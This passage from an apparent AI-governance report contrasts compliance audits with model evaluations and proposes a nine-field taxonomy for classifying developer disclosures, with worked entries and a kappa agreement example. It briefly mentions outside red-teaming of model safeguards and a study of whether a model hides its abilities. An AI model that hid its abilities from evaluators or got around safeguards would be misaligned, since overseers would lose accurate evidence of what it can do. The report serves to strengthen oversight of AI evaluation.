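The third layer is the vaguest. According to the National Law Review, the accord sets no criteria for an auditor's qualifications or independence and does not require anyone to publish the results. Anthropic could presumably meet this commitment by hosting Faculty, even if it kept the power to approve Faculty's reports. The EU Code's definition of independence would make that much harder.

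### Compliance audits and model evaluations

A company that signed the accord can bring in either an auditor to check whether the company followed its rules (a compliance audit) or an evaluator to test the model itself (a model evaluation).

Suppose a developer's framework contains three rules. Staff must test each new model on 100 hacking tasks before launch. If the model solves 50 or more, only vetted customers can use it. A safety committee must approve every launch.

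The company's new model solves 38 tasks, the committee approves it, and the company releases it to everyone. An Illinois auditor reads the test logs and the committee's minutes, confirms that staff tested the version customers got, and reports that the company substantially complied with its framework.

But the staff gave the model one attempt at each task and no hacking tools. When an outside evaluator gave the same model ten attempts and the tools any competent attacker would have, it solved 64. The auditor made no mistake, because the framework didn't specify the number of attempts or the tools. The company followed its rules but still released a model they were supposed to restrict.

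The opposite can happen too. Suppose the company's next model solves only 30 tasks under the evaluator's tougher conditions, and the evaluator correctly reports that it falls well below the limit. The evaluator can't see that the company broke two of its three rules. The company never ran its own test, and the committee didn't approve the launch until two days after it happened. This time the model was weak enough for the breach to do little harm, but the same habits could let a much more dangerous model through.

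There is some evidence that a test can find problems that a review of procedures would probably miss. During its embedded assessment at Anthropic, METR found several vulnerabilities that Charnock and colleagues describe as previously unknown. An auditor who confirmed only that Anthropic monitored its agents as documented could easily have missed them.

How much the two checks differ depends on the rules. The European Commission's chapter requires developers to draw out a model's abilities with at least state-of-the-art techniques, and to match the skill of the people who might misuse it. If the imaginary company had put these requirements in its framework, testing with one attempt and no tools would have breached them, and a competent auditor should have noticed. Auditing compliance with detailed testing rules can therefore reveal a good deal about a model, at least indirectly.

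Illinois requires the developer to describe its approach to each subject but lets it set its own thresholds and methods. The developer could also make its framework vaguer before an audit, but it would have to publish and justify any material change within 30 days, so critics could object.

The ban on misleading statements could close part of the gap. If the company knew about the score of 64 and told the public that its model was no use to serious hackers, an auditor could report a violation. If the company had never run a tougher test, it might claim good faith. The good-faith exception also requires the statement to be reasonable, so the company couldn't safely rely on ignorance if any competent tester would have used the tools. But an auditor would need to know a lot about model evaluation to make that argument.

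The two checks are also more useful together. An outside evaluator usually has to trust the developer about which version of the model it is testing and which safeguards customers will get. An auditor with access to the developer's records can confirm both and find out whether anyone acted on the evaluator's results before launch.

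## A taxonomy for comparing developer disclosures

A hospital comparing two developers could find that one has published a compliance auditor's report and the other an outside evaluation of its model. Both developers might say they had an independent audit, so counting audits wouldn't help the hospital choose. It would learn more from who ran each check, what they examined and who decided what to publish.

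The taxonomy below has nine fields for facts like these. None of the fields is "audit" or "self-audit", because people disagree about what those words mean. Readers can use the nine answers to judge whether a disclosure counts as an audit or self-audit under any of the rival definitions.

### One entry for each evaluation

Each entry describes a single evaluation because whole documents are too mixed to classify. The Astra system card, for example, contains OpenAI's own virology test, SecureBio's test and Irregular's total for attacks on real software and hardware, so no single label would fit all of it. Confusing documents with tests also leads to miscounting, as when Shieh and Monroe-White described 23 evaluations as 23 self-audits.

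The person filling in the entries starts a new one whenever the test, the evaluator or the tested set-up changes. Anthropic's test of how Opus 5 handles conversations about self-harm gets two entries because it was run both without a system prompt and with a near-final one for claude.ai. Companies building on the model need the first result, while claude.ai users need the second. The two entries share a group number so that anyone counting tests can count them as one.

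Coders work from published documents and record the source of each answer. If the documents don't give a clear answer for a field, coders write "unclear". They write "none" only when somebody has said there was none.

### The nine fields

| Field | Allowed values |
|---|---|
| Evaluator and relation to the developer | Developer; separate internal team; contractor; guest; outsider |
| Payment | Developer; shared fund; other source |
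| Who chose the scope and method | Developer; evaluator; both |
| Object tested | Earlier checkpoint; release candidate; released model; safeguards; organisation |
| Timing | Before the release decision; before launch, order unclear; after launch |
| Access | Public; extended outputs; internals; company |
| Criteria fixed in advance | Yes, with a dated record; yes, by the tester's account; no |
| Report and final say | Who published the result, and who could change or block the text |
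| Purpose | Release; second opinion; compliance; research |

*Relation.* A contractor does work the developer commissioned. A guest uses access the developer chose to give but works on its own account, as a government institute usually does. An outsider uses only what any customer can get. People have called all three "third-party". The relation can differ between two evaluations by the same organisation. METR evaluates some models in cooperation with companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, and others after release without the developer's involvement, so it would be a guest in the first case and an outsider in the second.

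*Payment* needs its own field because a tester can be unpaid and still have obligations to the developer, as METR did under its non-disclosure agreement for GPT-5.6 Sol. Coders should also note any free access or computing credit.

*Scope and method.* An outsider who reruns a developer's test with the same prompts could miss the same problems, which a different test might find. Coders record scope and method separately if different people chose them. For instance, a developer might ask a firm to test only for cyber risks but let the firm design the attacks.

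The *object* field is meant to prevent what Brundage and colleagues call abstraction errors, such as judging a whole company by a test of one product's safeguards. Coders also record the exact version and settings where they can.

*Timing.* A system card published on launch day can include a test from months earlier and one that finished after executives approved the launch. Only the earlier test could have influenced that decision. Developers seldom publish the decision date, so many tests will probably be classified as "before launch, order unclear."

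*Access.* "Full access" can mean different things. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, compares the EU's AI Act with draft rules for implementing it. The Act mentions APIs and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The draft adds model weights, the infrastructure that runs the model, inspection of the system's state, and whatever access the company's own employees have.

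The taxonomy groups the evaluator's access into four levels. *Public* access covers what a customer can see, and *extended outputs* include unreleased versions, chains of thought or answers with the safeguards off. *Internals* means weights, hidden layers or training data, and *company* access extends to internal code, records and staff. Coders record the deepest level the evaluator had and for how long. Without the duration, SecureBio's four days with Astra could be coded the same as the 20 or more days that the AEF-1 standard often calls for.

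*Criteria.* A developer that sees its model's score before choosing the warning threshold can set the threshold just above that score. *Best Practice*, guidance from a group of government institutes called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, tells evaluators to specify why they are testing and exactly what they want to measure before they begin. It allows some later changes, since an evaluator looking for the most a model can do may need to adjust the prompts between runs, for example to reduce refusals. The evaluator should document each change and its effect. Coders should therefore answer "no" if someone moved the threshold, but not merely because someone improved the prompts.

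*Report and final say.* An evaluator can do independent work and still have no control over what the public learns about it. This field records both who publishes the report and who can change it, because they aren't always the same organisation. Redactions alone don't show that a developer interfered, so it matters who decided on them and what they were allowed to remove. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by Canada's AI safety institute on the site of ISED, the country's industry department, recommends that evaluators themselves withhold jailbreak methods, dangerous biological or cyber data, and test questions that could end up in a model's training data.

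*Purpose.* A research finding can look like release testing once a developer cites it in a system card. One way to identify the purpose is to ask which decision the work could have changed. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports similar advice from France's evaluation institute, which recommends that evaluators with limited resources first work out what decision a test will inform, for whom, and which results would change the next step. A "second opinion" is work meant to check or accompany the developer's own assessment. It covers what the Frontier Model Forum calls "confirmation" and "robustness". What the Forum calls "supplementation" belongs under "release", because the developer uses it for its own assessment.

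### What existing templates cover

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) is the closest existing template. It lists 24 pieces of context to report, drawn from recommendations in 25 earlier papers, and groups them into three principles (justifications, assumptions and limitations) and six features: who the auditors are, what they evaluate, how they do it, their access and resources, the integrity of the process, and how others review the work.

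Their checklist is much longer than nine fields. It includes the auditors' expertise, whether anyone reviewed the report, and which changes to the model would make the result obsolete. A reader needs many of these details to judge the quality of a test. The nine fields mainly cover the arrangements around a test, so an entry could look excellent even though the test was poor.

Staufer and colleagues also scored 20 reports from 2023 to early 2025. They gave each feature 0 for no information, 1 for a minimal account and 2 for a comprehensive one. The average score was 1.25 for what was evaluated and 1.15 for how it was evaluated, but only 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for integrity, which includes how the auditors were selected and paid. No report gave conditions under which its results would become obsolete.

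The integrity scores are surprising because all seven reports from METR, Apollo Research and government institutes got 0. The only three reports that scored above 0 came from Cohere and Google, and these mostly described contracts with the people who provided human comparison scores, not with the evaluators. A 0 shows only that a report left this information out, so it isn't evidence of a conflict of interest. For example, METR says on its website that it takes no payment for such work, but a coder who read only its reports could miss this. This is a reason to let coders use other public sources.

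The main problem with using Audit Cards to compare disclosures is that each document gets one set of scores. OpenAI's o1 system card scored 1 for access, although OpenAI's staff and its outside testers presumably had very different access. Staufer and colleagues' checklist is also weaker on control, because it covers pay, selection, non-disclosure agreements and redactions, but not who had the final say over the text or whether the evaluation finished before the release decision.

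Their use of "audit" is even broader than Shieh and Monroe-White's in one respect, because it covers any formalised evaluation of a model by an organisation, whether or not it is part of a release. The 20 documents therefore include DeepSeek's papers on its own models. The broad definition is convenient for a reporting template, but it means a completed audit card wouldn't show that anybody had done an audit in the stricter sense.

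ISED has a shorter list of what evaluators should disclose at minimum: the purpose of a test, its method, the model and settings, the limits and uncertainty of the results, and possible conflicts of interest, including their relationship with the developer. The post is especially useful on uncertainty, which the taxonomy omits. If a model gets 83 of 100 questions right, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 74% to 89%, so another model that gets 87 right may be no better. Anyone who publishes entries from the taxonomy should include the result and its confidence interval with them.

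The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has written a guide that deals more with running tests than with disclosing them. It covers automated tests, mostly of what models can do, from choosing objectives to debugging the code. It leaves out attacks on safeguards, tests of how models tend to behave, and the interpretation of results. The guide would help an evaluator run a multiple-choice biology test properly, but it wouldn't cover Trajectory Labs' attack on Opus 5.

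*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rated what twelve companies promise in their written safety policies, using 65 weighted criteria. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. One criterion is called "replication of evaluations by third parties", but a company can meet it either by having outsiders repeat its tests or by outsourcing the tests entirely.

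Outside testing provides different evidence depending on whether it repeats the developer's own test or is the only test. If a developer's staff find that a model solves 38 hacking tasks and outsiders who repeat the test find that it solves 39, readers have a reason to trust the first number. If the developer hires a firm to run the only test, readers have no second number to compare, and the firm may have a reason to please its client. In the taxonomy, the first case would be a second opinion that used the developer's method, and the second would be a contractor's release evaluation.

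Stelling and colleagues do include editorial control, in the form of a commitment to let outside evaluators write their reports independently. All twelve companies scored 0% on it. Under the paper's weights, improving from 0% to 100% on this criterion would raise a company's overall score by less than 0.2 percentage points. The ratings predate the promises that Anthropic and OpenAI made about evaluators' independence in September 2026.

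| Field | Staufer and colleagues | ISED | Stelling and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation | Yes | Yes | Partly, since repeating and outsourcing count alike |
| Payment | Yes | Only as a possible conflict of interest | No |
| Who chose scope and method | The method, but not who chose it | The method, but not who chose it | Partly, through outside vetting of methods |
| Object tested | Yes | Yes | Capabilities, safeguards and governance |
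| Timing | Time allowed, but not the release decision | No | How often companies promise to test |
| Access | Yes, in detail | No | Partly |
| Criteria fixed in advance | No | No | Yes, as thresholds in the policy |
| Report and final say | Restrictions and redactions, but not the final say | Redactions, but not the final say | Yes, as a promise not to interfere |
| Purpose | Yes | Yes | Partly |

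Adding another form has drawbacks. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that thorough reporting takes time that auditors often lack, and that outsiders may be unable to verify what auditors disclose. ISED warns that an overly rigid approach could encourage gaming. According to UK AISI, the institutes' network has left open how flexible a report template should be. Nine short answers take less time than a full checklist, and a coder outside the company can attempt them without the evaluator's help. But a false statement in a system card would still produce a false entry, so each answer needs a source.

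### Rules for hard cases

Some evaluations fit the fields awkwardly, and coders who deal with them differently will get different totals. These rules cover the most common problems.

- *An outside test that only the developer describes.* The coder records the outsider as the evaluator and the developer as the publisher. For the four unnamed organisations that tried to get past Astra's safeguards, the relation to OpenAI, the payment and the final say are all "unclear". A coder shouldn't assume that they were contractors or that they were free to publish. If an evaluator publishes its own report, as Irregular did, the coder adds it to the same entry and notes any results that the developer left out.

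- *A test of an earlier checkpoint.* For UK AISI's cyber tests of Opus 5, the object is "earlier checkpoint", even though the results appear in the released model's card. More training could have made the model better at hacking or more likely to refuse, so the results don't carry over automatically. If the developer gives evidence that nothing relevant changed, the coder can mention it but should leave the field alone.

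- *A card or appendix that comes out after launch.* The date of the test determines the timing, not the date of the document. A late card can describe tests that were finished in time. Where there is no test date, the timing is "unclear". The same test can also have different answers for different models. The alignment tests in OpenAI's September 22 appendix came after launch for Astra but were part of the release for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

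- *A corrected result.* The coder keeps the old entry, marks it as replaced and links it to the new one. OpenAI's corrected HealthBench scores for Astra would otherwise look like a second test, or the mistake would vanish from the record.

- *A company research paper that a card cites.* The paper gets an entry only if its researchers tested the model in question. Anthropic's 2023 paper on discrimination tested Claude 2.0, so it would get an entry for that model, with the developer as evaluator and research as the purpose. If a card for a later Claude model cited it, it wouldn't count as a test of the later model. The preprint behind OpenAI's virology comparison gets no entry for Astra either, since OpenAI used it for the scores of human experts.

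The last rule would have removed some of the doubt about Shieh and Monroe-White's ten documents. The researchers could still have included Anthropic's research papers, but readers would have seen at once which tests belonged to a release.

### Four worked entries

The first two entries below come from Anthropic's card for Opus 5. The first is Anthropic's own test of conversations about self-harm, run with the near-final prompt, and the second is UK AISI's simulated attack on a company network. The third entry is METR's June 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol. The fourth is the part of SpecEval in which Ahmed and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 against OpenAI's published rules.

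| Field | Opus 5, self-harm conversations | Opus 5, network attack | GPT-5.6 Sol, METR's report | GPT-4.1, SpecEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation | Developer | Guest (government institute) | Guest (nonprofit) | Outsider (universities) |
| Payment | Developer | Other source (public money) | Other source | Unclear |
| Scope and method | Developer | Evaluator, within the access it got | Evaluator, within the access it got | Evaluator |
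| Object | Release candidate with a near-final prompt | Earlier checkpoint | Sol, with and without safeguards | Released model |
| Timing | Before launch, order unclear | Before launch, order unclear | Unclear | After launch |
| Access | Company | Extended outputs | Extended outputs, plus written answers from OpenAI | Public |
| Criteria fixed in advance | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Yes, OpenAI's published rules |
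| Report and final say | Anthropic; Anthropic | Anthropic, in the institute's words; unclear | METR; OpenAI had to approve | Researchers; researchers |
| Purpose | Release | Second opinion | Second opinion | Research |

The self-harm test used a near-final prompt, so the product tested was slightly different from the one people got on claude.ai. If Anthropic later repeated the test with the final prompt, that would be a new entry in the same group.

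The timing of METR's testing is unclear because the date of a post doesn't show when the testing took place or whether OpenAI had already decided to release the model. METR says it does this kind of work both to understand what frontier models can do and to try out arrangements for outside evaluation, so coders choose the main purpose and put the other in a note.

It's worth separating who publishes an evaluator's findings from who has the final say over them, because publishing its own report doesn't necessarily make an evaluator more independent. METR published its own report, but OpenAI had to approve it. UK AISI's findings appeared in Anthropic's card, and it's unclear whether Anthropic could have changed them.

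SpecEval has the clearest criteria, since OpenAI had published its rules before the researchers tested anything. However, Ahmed and colleagues chose the prompts partly by looking at how GPT-4.1 performed. "Yes" in this field therefore means only that the rules were set before testing, not that the sample of questions was fair.

Which of the four entries count as self-audits depends on the definition. Someone who counts every release-time evaluation as a self-audit would include the first two entries, and METR's if its testing was part of the release. Someone who cares about control would include Anthropic's own test but might hesitate over METR's because of the approval clause. Someone who requires a full check against a standard would probably call none of the four an audit, not even SpecEval, which had fixed criteria but no private evidence.

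### How the definition changes the total

Suppose a developer publishes a card with 20 evaluations. Its staff ran 14 and contractors ran three. A government institute ran two, but only the developer reported the results. A university group ran the last one and published the results independently. A journalist wants to know what share of the testing was external.

| What counts as external | Evaluations that qualify | Share of 20 |
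|---|---|---|
| Anyone outside the company ran it | 6 | 30% |
| Someone outside the company ran it, and not as a contractor | 3 | 15% |
| The evaluator wasn't a contractor and also published the result | 1 | 5% |

The developer could truthfully advertise 30%, while a critic describing the same card could truthfully complain that the figure was 5%. If the government institute then published its two results itself, the strictest figure would rise from 5% to 15% without any new tests.

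The total of 20 can change too. If the developer ran ten of its internal tests with two different prompts and listed each run separately, the card would have 30 evaluations, and the six external ones would make up only 20%, even under the broadest definition. Counting by group number avoids this.

The percentages also don't show how much each test matters. One careful study of whether a model hides its abilities could matter more than a dozen multiple-choice tests. The journalist would do better to report the counts behind the share ("14 internal, three by contractors, two by a government institute and one published independently") and let readers apply their own definition.

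### Whether coders agree

A taxonomy is of little use if two careful people apply it differently. One way to check for this is to have two coders independently classify the same evaluations and calculate Cohen's kappa, the measure of agreement beyond chance that Ahmed and colleagues used for their human raters.

Suppose two coders sort the 20 evaluations into internal and external, with these results.

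| | Second coder: internal | Second coder: external |
|---|---|---|
| First coder: internal | 13 | 1 |
| First coder: external | 2 | 4 |

The two coders agree on 17 of the 20 tests, or 85%. But the first coder labels 70% of the tests "internal" and the second labels 75% "internal", so they would often agree even if they assigned the labels at random at those rates. Both would say "internal" 0.70 × 0.75 = 52.5% of the time and "external" 0.30 × 0.25 = 7.5% of the time, so they would agree by chance on 60% of the tests.

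κ = (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.625

The coders therefore achieved 62.5% of the agreement available beyond chance. This is reasonable, but 20 evaluations are too few for a precise estimate. One more disagreement would reduce kappa to about 0.5 if chance agreement stayed at 60%.

The three disagreements may be more useful than the number. Perhaps the second coder followed the quality-management definition and treated two contractors as internal because the developer had commissioned their work. The third disagreement might be over a test that the developer's staff ran with a nonprofit's questions, like OpenAI's virology test, if the first coder looked at who ran the test and the second at who wrote it. Under the taxonomy's rules, the first coder would be right in all three cases, because contractors are coded separately and the evaluator is whoever ran the test. The coders could add these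 examples to their instructions and try again on a different card.

Coders should calculate kappa for each field separately, since an overall figure could hide a field that nobody understands. They should also publish the raw counts, because a very common answer can depress kappa, as it may have done in SpecEval. Suppose each coder marks payment as "unclear" in 19 of the 20 entries, but they disagree about which entry is the exception. They agree on 90% of the entries, but chance agreement is 90.5%, so kappa is slightly below zero. The low score would then mostly mean that developers had disclosed too little about payment to test the field properly.
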